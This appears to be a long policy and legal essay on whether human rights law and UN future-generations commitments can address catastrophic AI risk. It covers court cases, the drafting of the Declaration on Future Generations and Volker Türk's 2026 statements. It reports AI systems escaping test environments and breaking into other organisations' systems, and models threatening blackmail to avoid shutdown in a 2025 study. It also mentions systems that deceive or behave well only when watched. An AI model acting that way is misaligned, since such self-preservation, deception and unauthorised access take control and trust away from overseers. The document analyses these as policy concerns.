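*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is the most helpful of these cases on the right to life. For decades businesses and organised criminals had dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of Campania where nearly three million people live. The residents could not prove that the waste had made any particular person ill, and the European Court did not require them to. Italy had long known of a serious and genuine risk to life in the area, and scientific uncertainty about the effect on each individual did not excuse its slow response. The Court found that Italy had violated the right to life and gave it two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy.

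These decisions have made the law more favourable to complainants, though mostly by applying old tests more generously. In the Torres Strait case, the UN Human Rights Committee used nearly the same definition of a victim as in the missile case three decades earlier. The islanders met it because the sea was already flooding their village. Likewise, the Swiss women had lived through heatwaves and the Italians had breathed the smoke. None of these bodies found a violation of the right to life over a disaster that had yet to begin.

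### A complaint from Toronto

As of October 2026, no complaint about catastrophic AI risk is publicly known to be before a UN or regional human rights body, although one could be pending. The following example is therefore hypothetical. A company in Toronto is training an AI system that can break into computer networks and copy itself, and no Canadian law requires it to have outside safety tests or a reliable means of shutting the system down. A teacher who lives there complains that Canada is failing to protect her life. Canada accepts individual complaints, as France and South Korea do.

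Jurisdiction would be easy to establish because she lives in Canada. It would be harder to establish for someone in another country whose power grid the system might attack. General comment No. 36 and the *Sacchi* decision would support that person's argument for jurisdiction, and the European Court's ruling in the Portuguese case would count against it.

The teacher's complaint would probably fail on victim status, because she faces the same danger as everyone else in Toronto, and arguably everyone else on Earth. The Committee would not reject her complaint just because many people shared her position, but it would want her to show something specific to her own situation. Her claim would be stronger if she depended on a ventilator at home, since a power cut could kill her within hours and the Committee gave weight to the islanders' vulnerability. Even then, she would have to show that an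 attack on the grid was more than a theoretical possibility.

Her chances would be much better after a first serious accident. If an escaped system had already shut down a Toronto hospital for a day while she was a patient there, she could describe a harm that had begun and might recur. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 are useful evidence that systems can escape, but they are not known to have endangered anyone's life.

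Canada could argue that the danger was not imminent whether or not she gave a date. If she said that loss of control was likely within ten years, its lawyers could reply, as the Committee did to Teitiota, that this left time to intervene. If she gave no date, they could call the danger conjecture. Her best answer is that a government can still move people as the sea rises, whereas the useful measures against an AI system that nobody can stop all have to come before it escapes. This is a good argument, but the Committee showed no interest when the Dutch complainants in the nuclear case asked it to think differently about imminence.

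She might find causation easier to prove than climate complainants do. Almost everyone contributes to greenhouse gas emissions, while few companies train the most capable AI systems, and Canada could order the Toronto company to stop. Canada would object that a similar system built in California would threaten her anyway. The Committee on the Rights of the Child and the European Court both rejected a comparable argument about other countries' emissions. But climate harm accumulates, so each country's reduction helps a little. If one escaped AI system is enough to cause the disaster, stopping one company may reduce the danger only slightly.

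She would also have to go to the Canadian courts first. The Port Hope decision suggests she would start with a lawsuit against the company, an application for an order against any regulator with a duty to act, and a claim under section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects life and security of the person. The section 7 claim would face a discouraging precedent in *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen* (1985), where peace groups argued that American cruise missile tests in Canada violated that section by making nuclear war more likely. The Supreme Court threw the case out because that connection was too speculative.

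The Committee would probably expect her to try a Canadian lawsuit, even if her lawyers argued that this precedent makes one pointless. The Torres Strait Islanders succeeded with that argument about Australian courts because Australia's highest court had ruled that state bodies owe no duty of care for failing to regulate environmental harm, and Australia did not identify any effective alternative. Her lawyers would have only one forty-year-old decision about missiles, which is weaker support.

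That could take years, and the Committee could then take several more, as it took over three years to decide the Torres Strait case. The company would have replaced the system long before then. She could ask the Committee to request a halt to training in the meantime, but the Tahitians wanted something similar from France and did not get it.

A complaint about resilience would have a better chance than one about the developer. The teacher could demand emergency generators, as the islanders demanded sea walls, if an accident had already exposed weak back-up power at her hospital. Canada could provide the generators without anyone else's cooperation. The teacher would not have to prove much about how AI systems behave, but her complaint would not stop the company from training its model.

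The outcome would probably be similar in France or South Korea. A French complainant would have to choose between the UN Human Rights Committee and the European Court, because France accepted the complaints procedure on condition that the Committee would not consider matters another international body had examined. The European Court allowed the Swiss association to sue, but it based that permission on the special features of climate change and did not extend it to the associations in the Italian waste case. Both countries could also point to laws on the most capable AI models. France has the European Union's AI Act, and South Korea has its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Committee gave Kiribati credit for the adaptation measures it was already taking, and a state with a working AI law would expect similar treatment.

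### Complaints against the United States and China

The teacher could not bring her complaint against the United States or China, which host most frontier developers, because neither accepts individual complaints under the ICCPR. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, does not accept them either, though its residents can apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

Another government could in theory complain about the United States, if it too had accepted the Committee's procedure for disputes between states. No government is known to have used that procedure since the Covenant came into force in 1976. A small country that depends on American trade or protection is unlikely to become the first by filing a complaint about AI.

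Individuals have one international route for a claim against the United States, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. It accepts petitions under the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, a 1948 text that includes the right to life. In 2005 Inuit from Canada and Alaska petitioned the Commission, arguing that American greenhouse gas emissions were destroying their way of life. The Commission declined to process the petition the following year because the information did not allow it to decide whether the facts would amount to a violation. A petition about a future AI disaster would start from a weaker position, since the Inuit could already describe thinning ice and eroding coasts. The Commission might be more receptive after two decades of climate litigation, but the United States has long maintained that the Declaration does not bind it.

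No regional human rights court has jurisdiction over China, but China has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects every child's right to life. The Committee on the Rights of the Child can therefore question Chinese officials about AI safety when it reviews the country, although it cannot hear complaints from Chinese children.

### Routes that need no victim

Campaigners can avoid most of these hurdles by asking a committee to raise the danger when it reviews a state's report, instead of bringing a complaint. The committee can ask about a danger without anyone having to prove that it affects them personally. Such a review is the easiest way to get the American government to answer a right-to-life question about AI in public, but the opportunity is rare because the Human Rights Committee, which last questioned the United States in October 2023, now works on an eight-year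 cycle. Governments can also refuse to attend, as the United States did for its separate review by the Human Rights Council in November 2025.

Letters from UN experts are quicker. The Human Rights Council's independent experts cover subjects including unlawful killings and business conduct, and they can write to companies and to any government, whatever treaties it has ratified. In 2023 a group of them wrote to the oil company Saudi Aramco and to banks that finance it about how its business affects the climate. A similar letter could ask an AI company how it would shut down a system that had copied itself outside the company's network. The company could ignore the letter, but the experts would normally publish it and any reply.

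A new general comment, or an addition to the one on the right to life, would last longer. The Committee could say that states must supervise the development of AI systems that might escape control, and then refer to that passage in every later review. Drafting the existing comment took more than three years, and the nuclear complaints show that such a text does not remove the requirement that complainants be victims. It would mainly support questions to governments and arguments in national courts.

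The Human Rights Council could act sooner by asking the High Commissioner's office for a report on AI and the right to life or by appointing an expert on the subject. Either step would require a majority of the members voting, and campaigners would have to find a government willing to propose it.

The most authoritative statement would come from an advisory opinion, in which a court explains the law without deciding a dispute. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice what states must do to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, as it did for climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gives regional advisory opinions, which a single government in the Americas can request. Colombia requested the court's 2017 opinion on the environment, which the UN Human Rights Committee cited in Teitiota's case.

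An advisory opinion would not bind the United States or China. It could also give a court's backing to governments that want to do little, because the judges might find that present law requires little more than reasonable effort and an exchange of information. Much would depend on how the question was worded. A request about states' duties to prevent foreseeable deaths from AI would raise legal issues the judges know well, while one about human extinction would require them to assess a danger on which scientists still disagree.

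## The case for future-generations language

Complaints about future disasters usually fail because the complainant cannot show that the danger affects her more than anyone else. Campaigners who speak for future generations do not need a complainant who can show this. They argue that people alive now may do something irreversible to people who are not yet alive to object, and they take that argument to governments in the General Assembly rather than to a committee that decides cases.

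### People who cannot speak

*Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023), a University of Oxford policy brief, gives the fullest version of this case. It starts with legitimacy, arguing that a system of government should take account of everyone whose life it predictably affects. Today's decisions will affect people born in 2080, who have no vote and no lobbyists. Young children cannot argue their own case either, but we still expect institutions to protect them.

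The brief gives most weight on future people's behalf to issues where a decision lasts far into the future, has a large effect, and is still in our hands. Few policies meet all three conditions. A badly designed pension system hurts the next generation, but they can reform it. If people permanently lost control of AI, their descendants could not undo the loss. Hale and colleagues list AI systems not aligned with human values among the most worrying existential risks, and add that future people are powerless to defend "their own right to life".

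Short political terms make catastrophic AI risks easy to ignore. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.2 per cent a year (an invented figure), a government with a four-year term would face a risk of about 0.8 per cent, which it might well leave to its successor. Over the 80-year life of a child born today, the risk would be 1 − 0.998⁸⁰, or about 15 per cent. Each government's neglect looks tolerable on its own, but few parents would accept the combined risk. No single country has enough reason to act either, because it bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only a small share of the benefit.

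Some philosophers take the arithmetic much further. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify delaying humanity's spread into space by more than ten million years. That result depends on giving full weight to vast numbers of people who may never exist, and few diplomats would accept it. The case at the UN does not need this result. Hale and colleagues think the world spends far too little on these risks even if only people now alive count.

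More than 10 billion people will probably be born before 2100, mostly in countries that are now poor or middle-income, according to the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023). Campaigners can therefore tell ambassadors from these countries that most of the people at stake, at least this century, will be born in countries like theirs.

Governments have also accepted the principle many times. By January 2023 the General Assembly had referred to future generations in 394 resolutions, and by 2021, 81 of 196 national constitutions mentioned them. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, 2025) reports that the UN's 193 member states adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, with the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex. Nearly every government let the Declaration through without objecting to its central promise,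 though "193 states have pledged" is slightly too strong, since Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact and Russia tried to amend it on the day.

### How existential risk reached the UN agenda

The Declaration grew out of *Our Common Agenda*, a report that Secretary-General António Guterres published in September 2021. He used the term "existential risk" three times in it and called for work to define such risks. Later that month he told the General Assembly that he would appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations (Hashmi, 2021, *UN Chief Says Will Appoint Special Envoy For Future Generations*).

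The UN report pleasantly surprised people who worried about extinction. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them exchange ideas, finm and Balwit wrote in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* that the report used the concepts of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. They saw signs of "unexpectedly strong interest from the UN".

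The ambassadors of Fiji and the Netherlands consulted governments and campaigners in 2022 and received 75 written submissions. Brandt and Prasad (2022) admitted in a covering letter to their summary that they could not reflect all of the sometimes conflicting views. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, founded in Geneva in 2021, was among the groups trying to interest diplomats in catastrophic risk during these years. It helped make the subject familiar in UN circles, though its influence is hard to separate from that of Guterres's own staff.

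Guterres's 2023 policy brief shows how much the Declaration might have contained. He suggested that governments recognise "an era of existential threats", accept a duty to protect future generations from foreseeable harm, and commit themselves to "the continued existence of humanity and preservation of the human species". He borrowed this last commitment from a declaration that UNESCO's members adopted in 1997, so governments had already accepted something close to it. He also wanted a regular report on global risks and a new commission under the General Assembly.

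In February 2024, a few weeks before the first draft, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for "long-view leadership". The Elders are a group of former heads of state and other senior figures founded by Nelson Mandela, and the institute campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, who included the former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, listed ungoverned AI with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as threats, and asked governments to start building global rules for it. They used the language of risk to describe the threats and the language of future generations to describe the leadership they wanted.

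### What governments took out of the drafts

None of this specific language reached the final Declaration. AI, extinction and existential risk do not appear in it or in any of the four drafts that the co-facilitators, by then the ambassadors of Jamaica and the Netherlands, circulated in 2024. Several other ideas became weaker over the course of the drafts.

| Text | Rights of future people | Special Envoy | Wording on technology |
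|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's brief, March 2023 | "preserving the rights" of future generations | Endorse the appointment | "safe development of technology" |
| Zero draft, March 2024 | Rights to prosperity and health | "Encourage" | "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Revision 1, May 2024 | Right to health only | "Encourage" | "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" |
| Revision 2, July 2024 | Right to health only | "Request" | "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" |
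| Revision 3, August 2024 | None | "Take note" | "responsible and ethical use" |
| Final text, September 2024 | None | "Take note" | "responsible and ethical use" |

The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) would have had governments "respect, protect and fulfill" the "needs, interests and rights" of future generations. "Respect, protect and fulfill" is the standard formula for a state's human rights duties. The *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* kept only "needs and interests" in that passage. The final text still commits governments to human rights in general but assigns none specifically to people who do not yet exist.

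The wording on the envoy became stronger, then much weaker. In the United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*, the Assembly would have asked the Secretary-General to appoint the envoy, although this was still one of several bracketed options. A month later, in the United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*, it merely took note of his proposal, which in UN usage means acknowledging the proposal without approving it.

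The same revision removed the word "safe" from both passages on technology. The General Assembly had used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" for AI in a resolution that March, so "safe" was probably the closest the Declaration came to AI safety. The revision also removed the reference to the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's other annex. Revision 3 added a goal of "a safer world without nuclear weapons", but that was gone by September.

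The co-facilitators put revision 3 under a "silence procedure", meaning that it would stand unless someone objected within three days. Several governments objected. *Broken Silence* (Surasky, 2024) names the United States, Russia and some developing countries among them, but it also misidentifies one of the two co-facilitating countries, so its list may not be reliable. These objections cannot explain the loss of rights, the weaker envoy wording or the missing word "safe", because negotiators had already made those concessions in the draft that the governments rejected. The drafts do not record who demanded them.

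Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* overstated what was left when it reported that governments had acknowledged the "rights of future generations" and recommended an envoy. Governments had done neither, and a campaigner who repeats these claims to a diplomat who sat through the talks will quickly lose credibility.

### What campaigners can still use

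The most useful promise on AI is to "mitigate the associated risks" of "existing, new and emerging technologies" through effective governance. This plainly covers a system that could shut down a country's water supply, but most of the sentence containing the promise is about digital divides, training and the transfer of technology to poorer countries. A government asked about loss of control could therefore, with some justification, describe its rural broadband programme in reply.

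In two other passages of the United Nations text, governments promise to use foresight to anticipate future risks when they make policy, and to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges". This preparation includes avoiding risks as well as responding to them. A campaigner could reasonably ask a ministry whether it has studied what would happen if an AI system escaped control and attacked the power grid. If it has not, it has neglected a commitment its government made, although it has broken no law.

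The best opportunity is probably the high-level meeting that the General Assembly has to hold to review the Declaration during its 83rd session, from September 2028 to September 2029. The Secretary-General has to write a report for it. Earlier drafts offered options for an annual report, a yearly forum or a review every five years, so a single meeting is much less than campaigners hoped for. Still, they know when it will happen and who will write the report, and they could ask for a chapter on AI that uses the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

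Yusuf and colleagues observed in March 2025 that nobody had yet tried to connect the Declaration with the Global Digital Compact, which does deal with AI, and proposed a Global AI Foresight Network to do so. The proposal suits both texts, but it depends on governments choosing to read general promises about the future as promises about AI.

The Declaration's timetable is a weakness, because a review that begins in late 2028 can do nothing about a loss of control in 2027. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems before the Declaration was two years old.

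### The envoy nobody has appointed

An envoy would have spoken for future generations inside the UN. Guterres wanted the envoy to advise governments, promote foresight and draw attention to the long-term effects of current decisions. The envoy could not have blocked those decisions, but an official with that title could have raised loss of control over AI at meetings where no government wanted to bring it up.

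The idea of a UN envoy for future generations appeared in some form in the 1987 Brundtland report on sustainable development, according to United Nations University, and the World Future Council, a campaign group, has pressed for it for more than a decade. In a 2013 report to governments, Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, listed a high commissioner or special envoy among the options, but neither post was created. In October 2024, two weeks after the Summit of the Future, the senior UN official Guy Ryder said that Ban's successor, António Guterres, would appoint an envoy "in the coming weeks". As of October 2026, there is no public sign of an appointment.

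The UN has finished the envoy's terms of reference, but its *Paragraph 32(a)*, part of the public record of how it is carrying out the Declaration, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and internal reforms. According to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026), the governments on the UN's budget committee refused to fund the post in June 2025. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* suggests that philanthropists pay for it instead. That might get the envoy into office sooner, but if the money came from donors known for their concern about AI, opponents could accuse them of buying the agenda.

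Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor. In the meantime, Tilbury points to less visible work. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a group of governments that support the Declaration, and the UN planned to name an official responsible for future generations in each agency. The European Commission moved faster and adopted a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. Tilbury describes it as dealing mostly with education, jobs, housing, health and regional inequality. These subjects suit such a strategy, but they also suggest that officials left to apply the language of future generations will use it mainly for social and economic policy rather than catastrophic risk.

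### Whether future people have rights

Some lawyers think the phrase "needs and interests" is far too weak. In February 2023 a group of human rights experts meeting in the Netherlands adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which state that people not yet born have human rights. The Principles argue that the Universal Declaration and the main treaties protect all members of the human family and set no time limit. On this view, a child born in 2090 will hold the same rights as one born today, and governments must not make decisions now that would make those rights impossible to respect. The Principles also state that they do not recognize any right of an embryo or fetus to be born.

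Attributing rights to future people appeals to AI campaigners because governments can override an interest more easily than a right. A finance minister may decide that cheaper medicine next year matters more than the vague interests of people in 2090, but she would find it harder to justify permanently depriving them of self-government.

The Principles carry the authority of the experts who signed them, but no government has to follow them. A year after they appeared, negotiators began work on the Declaration with a draft that recognised some rights of future generations. By August, the negotiators had removed all of those rights. Their removal does not prove the experts wrong about the law, but a campaigner can hardly claim that governments agree with them.

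Hale and colleagues describe *Neubauer*, a 2021 climate case in which Germany's Constitutional Court held that one generation may not use up most of the carbon budget and leave the next to make cuts so drastic that people lose much of their freedom. The court relied on the freedom of young people already alive and on the state's general duty towards those who come later. It did not recognise unborn people as holding constitutional rights today. The reasoning suits loss of control over AI fairly well, since that too could take away people's freedom decades after the decision that caused it. A child who is ten in 2026 will be 74 in 2090, and she can already bring a complaint about a decision that threatens her freedom later in life.

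### The non-identity problem

Rights for future people also face a difficulty that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a few months later, that child would have been someone else. Any large policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists.

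Suppose governments fail to regulate AI, and in 2035 people permanently lose control of the systems that run the world economy. Amina, born in 2090, has enough to eat and enjoys much of her life, but neither she nor anyone else has a say in how society works. If governments had agreed on a strict treaty in 2027, the people alive in 2090 would have had better lives, but Amina would probably not have been among them, because her grandparents would probably never have met. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the governments' failure made her worse off.

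Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which they live worse lives is worse, even if the people in each outcome are different. This principle is enough to condemn the governments' choice, but it compares two possible populations and gives Amina no personal complaint.

Defenders of her rights can instead argue that a government wrongs a person by creating conditions in which nobody can respect her basic rights, even if she would not otherwise exist. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most people would say that the parents wronged the child, even though its life may be worth living and it would never have been born without the sale.

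The example is persuasive, and it covers Amina if losing any share in government is bad enough to count. People will disagree about how bad a loss must be to count.

The phrase "needs and interests" avoids some of this trouble. People alive in 2090 will need water and want some control over their society, so a government can plan for them without knowing who they are. The phrase has less legal force than "rights" but is easier to defend.

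Future-generations language fits extinction less well, though extinction is what many AI campaigners fear most. If AI kills everyone in 2040, the people who would have been born later will never exist, so nobody will have wronged them. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Anyone who agrees with him will see no victims of extinction beyond those it kills, while philosophers who think that additional good lives make the world better will also see an enormous loss in the lives that never happen.

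The Declaration defines future generations as those "who will inherit this planet". This definition does not help with extinction because it takes their existence for granted, an assumption Hale and colleagues had warned against. UNESCO's 1997 declaration is more useful because it asks present generations to ensure the "perpetuation of humankind", a responsibility that holds even if there is no victim. A campaigner who wants to talk about extinction should probably rely on that responsibility rather than on wrongs done to the unborn. The language of future generations best fits scenarios in which people survive but never regain control.

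### Humphreys and his critics

Stephen Humphreys, a law professor at the London School of Economics, rejects the language of future generations altogether. In *Against Future Generations* (2022), an article mainly about climate change, he argues that this language directs attention away from people already harmed by rich countries' emissions. He also distrusts anyone who claims to speak for people who cannot contradict them.

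Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla replied the following year that he had relied on a narrow and largely Western idea of generations. In many Indigenous and other non-Western traditions, duties to ancestors, the living and descendants belong together. They argued that communities in poorer countries use the language of future generations to demand justice now as well as later. Wewerinke-Singh also worked on Vanuatu's campaign for an International Court of Justice opinion on climate change. In that opinion, issued in 2025, the court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' duties.

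Guterres and Humphreys disagree mainly about whether concern for the future crowds out concern for the present. Guterres's brief denies any trade-off, but the two can conflict. A government that hires AI inspectors cannot spend the same money on nurses, and strict limits on AI could delay treatments for people who are ill now. Humphreys's worry has less force for an AI catastrophe than for talk about the distant climate, though, because the disaster would kill living people first. A campaigner can answer much of that worry by mentioning living people before future generations.

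His suspicion of self-appointed spokespeople is more troublesome. A technology company could also claim to speak for future generations and say that they would want cures and cheap energy as early as possible. Hale and colleagues avoid guessing what future people will want and would protect their freedom to decide for themselves. This approach usually favors caution, because a later generation can make up for a slow start with AI but cannot undo a permanent loss of control. However, it does not settle how long a government should ask patients to wait when they may die waiting.

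## How advocates and the UN human rights chief combined the vocabularies in 2026

Stephen Humphreys objects to the language of future generations because it distracts from people who are suffering now. One answer is to include both groups in the same argument. On this view, a welfare office that refuses people benefits because of a biased algorithm and a company that loses control of its most capable AI system both create human rights problems, because each has built or bought a powerful system that other people must live with and cannot check. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, became the best-known advocate of this position in September 2026.

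The practical argument for combining the vocabularies is that many of the remedies are the same. If a law gave independent inspectors access to a company's model, documentation and test environment, they could check whether the model marks down job applicants from a particular ethnic group and whether it tries to copy itself onto other machines. A government that would never fund an office to prevent human extinction might well fund one that investigates AI incidents, and that office would already exist if an incident turned out to be very serious.

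The overlap is only partial, though. Inspectors can look for discrimination in a system already in use by comparing how it treats different groups, but they have to check before release whether a system might escape human control, and it may behave differently during a test. The usual remedies for discrimination, correction and compensation, assume that people still control the system and that the victims are alive.

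### Türk's earlier warnings

Türk had been talking about AI and human rights well before he mentioned extinction. In November 2025 he warned a UN forum on business and human rights that generative AI could become a "Frankenstein's monster". He thought it threatened the rights to privacy, political participation, free expression and work, according to Space Daily. The UN News headline, *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025), emphasized the present.

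He mentioned Frankenstein again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, while expressing concern about developers who do not understand basic social and ethical principles. In its summary of his interview there, UN News (2026) listed inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk from the rapid spread of AI.

His office published a long report on states' obligations on 18 June. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes the report's central idea as human rights due diligence, meaning that states and companies should keep checking how a system affects people's rights and fix the problems they find. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* gives examples of the harms, including unlawful surveillance, the automated denial of public services and military uses.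 The office also told states to ban or not use systems whose serious risks they could not effectively reduce. That is already a kind of red line, but the examples are about what people do to each other with AI.

Türk's warning about existential risk therefore appeared between 18 June and 7 September, most likely because of two events in July. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. When reporters asked what Türk meant, a spokesperson for his office cited the Hugging Face break-in and said it suggested that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, according to GDN Online. Türk had also just won a second four-year term, over opposition from Russia and the United States, and may have felt freer to speak, though that would better explain a blunter tone than a new subject.

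### The speech of 7 September

Türk opened the Human Rights Council's autumn session with a half-hour speech that included a short passage on AI. In *HRC 63*, Türk (2026) began the passage by describing "unfamiliar, even unprecedented" threats to people's rights. He complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI and that delay benefited only the companies and their owners. He then warned that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, a fear he said he had in common with "industry insiders".

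He based this warning on the authority of people inside the industry and did not derive it from any right. He named no treaty, mentioned no duty to protect life, and turned to the "human rights impacts of AI" only afterwards, with the word "also", when he spoke about employment, democracy and the environment. Relying on insiders is awkward in a speech in which he accused the industry's owners of serving themselves, but the employees who warn about a product are often not the people who profit most from it. A sceptical ambassador could still ask why the UN's human rights chief was passing on the opinion of AI engineers instead of giving a view based on his own mandate.

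Another passage in the same speech shows how Türk usually deals with the right to life. He said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. In that case he could point to three deaths, a responsible state and a type of weapon to prohibit, none of which he had for existential risk.

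Instead he proposed that AI has become "too powerful" when it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers so that they will not turn it off. Both examples have a basis in fact. Gizmodo linked the first to the summer's break-ins, which affected real companies, and the second to research that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic tested 16 models in invented office scenarios, and some threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down.

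The test is vivid, but it would need a lot of work before governments could put it in an agreement. Attempted blackmail shows how a system behaves under pressure, but a fairly weak system might attempt it, and a much more capable one might pass because it behaves well whenever anyone is watching. A ban on escaping is too late once a system has escaped, so the rule would have to apply to the developer earlier, and somebody would have to decide which test results should stop a release.

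Türk wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in the supply chain, to agree on red lines, which he did not list. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry, and called these the minimum. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the European Union already has some red lines in its AI Act, which bans social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and a few other practices. Those bans all cover what people may do with AI, whereas Türk was talking about limits on what a system may be capable of doing.

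The Next Web also reported, probably wrongly, that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The UN's transcript has no company names in the passage on AI, and Gizmodo reported that he named none. The transcript omits anything he said in languages other than English, but he gave the AI passage in English. The mistake may have come from a story by the news agency AFP, carried by Prothom Alo as *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, which mentioned Anthropic and Meta as background. The speech is not reliable evidence for campaigners who want to say that the UN has singled out particular companies.

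### What the letter added

Türk had promised the Council he would write to AI companies within days. On 14 September he published an open letter to companies and states, titled "To protect human rights now and into the future, we must govern AI urgently". The letter is much closer to a single argument than the speech was.

He started with present harms such as documented discrimination, more powerful surveillance, disinformation, and automated services that leave poor and marginalised people further behind. "AI harms are not hypothetical," he wrote, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. He then said that AI agents can now turn a goal into a series of actions with little or no supervision, and that advanced systems had recently got round safeguards, deceived people and pursued objectives in ways their developers did not expect. If such systems failed, they could paralyse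 essential services. In a passage that Insider.gr quotes, he warned that whole populations could lose clean water, heating and access to their money, and that AI was already weakening the safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

This supplies the link to the right to life that was missing from the speech, since patients die when a hospital has no water or heating. It also brings Türk's warning close to the cyberattacks on essential services that the Human Rights Committee's general comment already covers. Türk listed life first among the rights at risk, ahead of food, privacy, health and security, whereas the Scientific Panel had left it out of its opening list in July.

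Türk reached that list by writing that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" that would affect generations to come, then adding, "In other words, all human rights are at risk." But these are different claims. The invention of printing was an irreversible change that violated no one's rights, and a government can violate people's rights for a month and then stop. To connect the two, Türk needed the further claim that the people of 2090 could no longer recover control of AI and would therefore be unable to protect their own rights. He may well have believed this, but it needs an argument, and the phrase "in other words" obscures that need.

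The meaning of "existential risk" also became looser. In the speech it was a risk to humanity, but in the letter the race to build more powerful AI brought "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), which republished UN News' account. A danger to every aspect of life is vaguer than a danger to humanity's survival and covers much more, including harms from which any society would recover. The week before, his spokesperson had similarly explained the existential risk as disruption to infrastructure and democratic institutions. The looser meaning makes the claim easier for a human rights official to defend, but it also allows a government to say that it is dealing with existential risk when it has only improved its protection against online fraud.

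The letter was considerably more precise about what to do. For companies, Türk asked for:

- automated monitoring of how models behave, and the sharing of effective safeguards and lessons from incidents across the industry;
- human rights due diligence that includes agreed safety standards, with independent monitoring inside each company;
- immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop more capable AI, until researchers have made it safe.

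He thought this kind of cooperation within the industry was urgent but "nowhere near sufficient". States that host the leading companies, chiefly the United States and China, had "a particular obligation" to make them behave responsibly. He wanted these states to require independent verification by technically competent people with access to models and testing environments, and to make companies report serious incidents. He also wanted an independent body to be able to investigate immediately, with full access. He wrote that AI systems should have no legal personality and that identifiable humans must stay responsible for what agents do. elbalad.news' *مفوض الأمم المتحدة لحقوق الإنسان يطالب بإجراءات عاجلة لضبط الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that he wanted clear legal liability for harm.

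Two of these demands go beyond what human rights bodies normally ask for. Under the right to life, a state has to investigate when people die. Türk wanted serious incidents in testing investigated even if nobody had been hurt, much as aviation authorities examine near misses. This suits loss of control well, because a near miss may be the only chance to learn anything. The limit on recursive self-improvement goes further. Türk called it a precaution, and because it would last until the research was complete, it would in effect make developers wait for evidence of safety. He did not have to show that international law reverses the burden of proof in this way, because he was asking companies to act, not telling them what the law required. He did not say who would decide that the research was complete.

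The letter's treatment of future generations is less developed. Türk wrote that AI safety means protecting future generations as well as people and institutions today, but none of his demands would give those generations a representative or a procedure. He ended with "the generation now entering adulthood", which will live with decisions it had no say in. That was a sensible choice because eighteen-year-olds already exist, so he did not need to settle whether unborn people have rights.

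### Who decides what risks to take

By November Türk was putting more emphasis on who held power over AI. At the RightsX summit in Geneva on 19 November, he said that a select few governed AI "in an almost mediaeval way" and that five companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, The Straits Times reported. He repeated his warnings about biased algorithms and distorted public debate, then turned to the possibility that AI will cause civilisation to collapse. Anyone discussing the odds of that, he said, should also ask "who decides what chances we take?"

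This is probably Türk's best combination of the vocabularies, because it does not depend on a particular probability. Suppose a company's directors believe that their next model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and think the benefits justify the risk. A critic who argues only about risk has to show that the estimate is too low or that a 2 per cent chance is too high. Türk could accept the estimate and still object that the directors had no authority to take that risk on behalf of millions of people. He had made nearly the same point in the September letter, writing that no company should decide alone "which risks the world must accept".

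The argument also connects catastrophe with discrimination better than the list of threatened rights does, because someone refused a loan by an algorithm and someone who might be killed by an escaped system have both had a decision imposed on them. But if the objection is that nobody consulted the public, a parliament could remove it by voting to accept the 2 per cent, and the danger would remain. People in other countries and anyone born later would have had no vote. To object to the parliament's decision, Türk would have to return to the right to life or to future generations.

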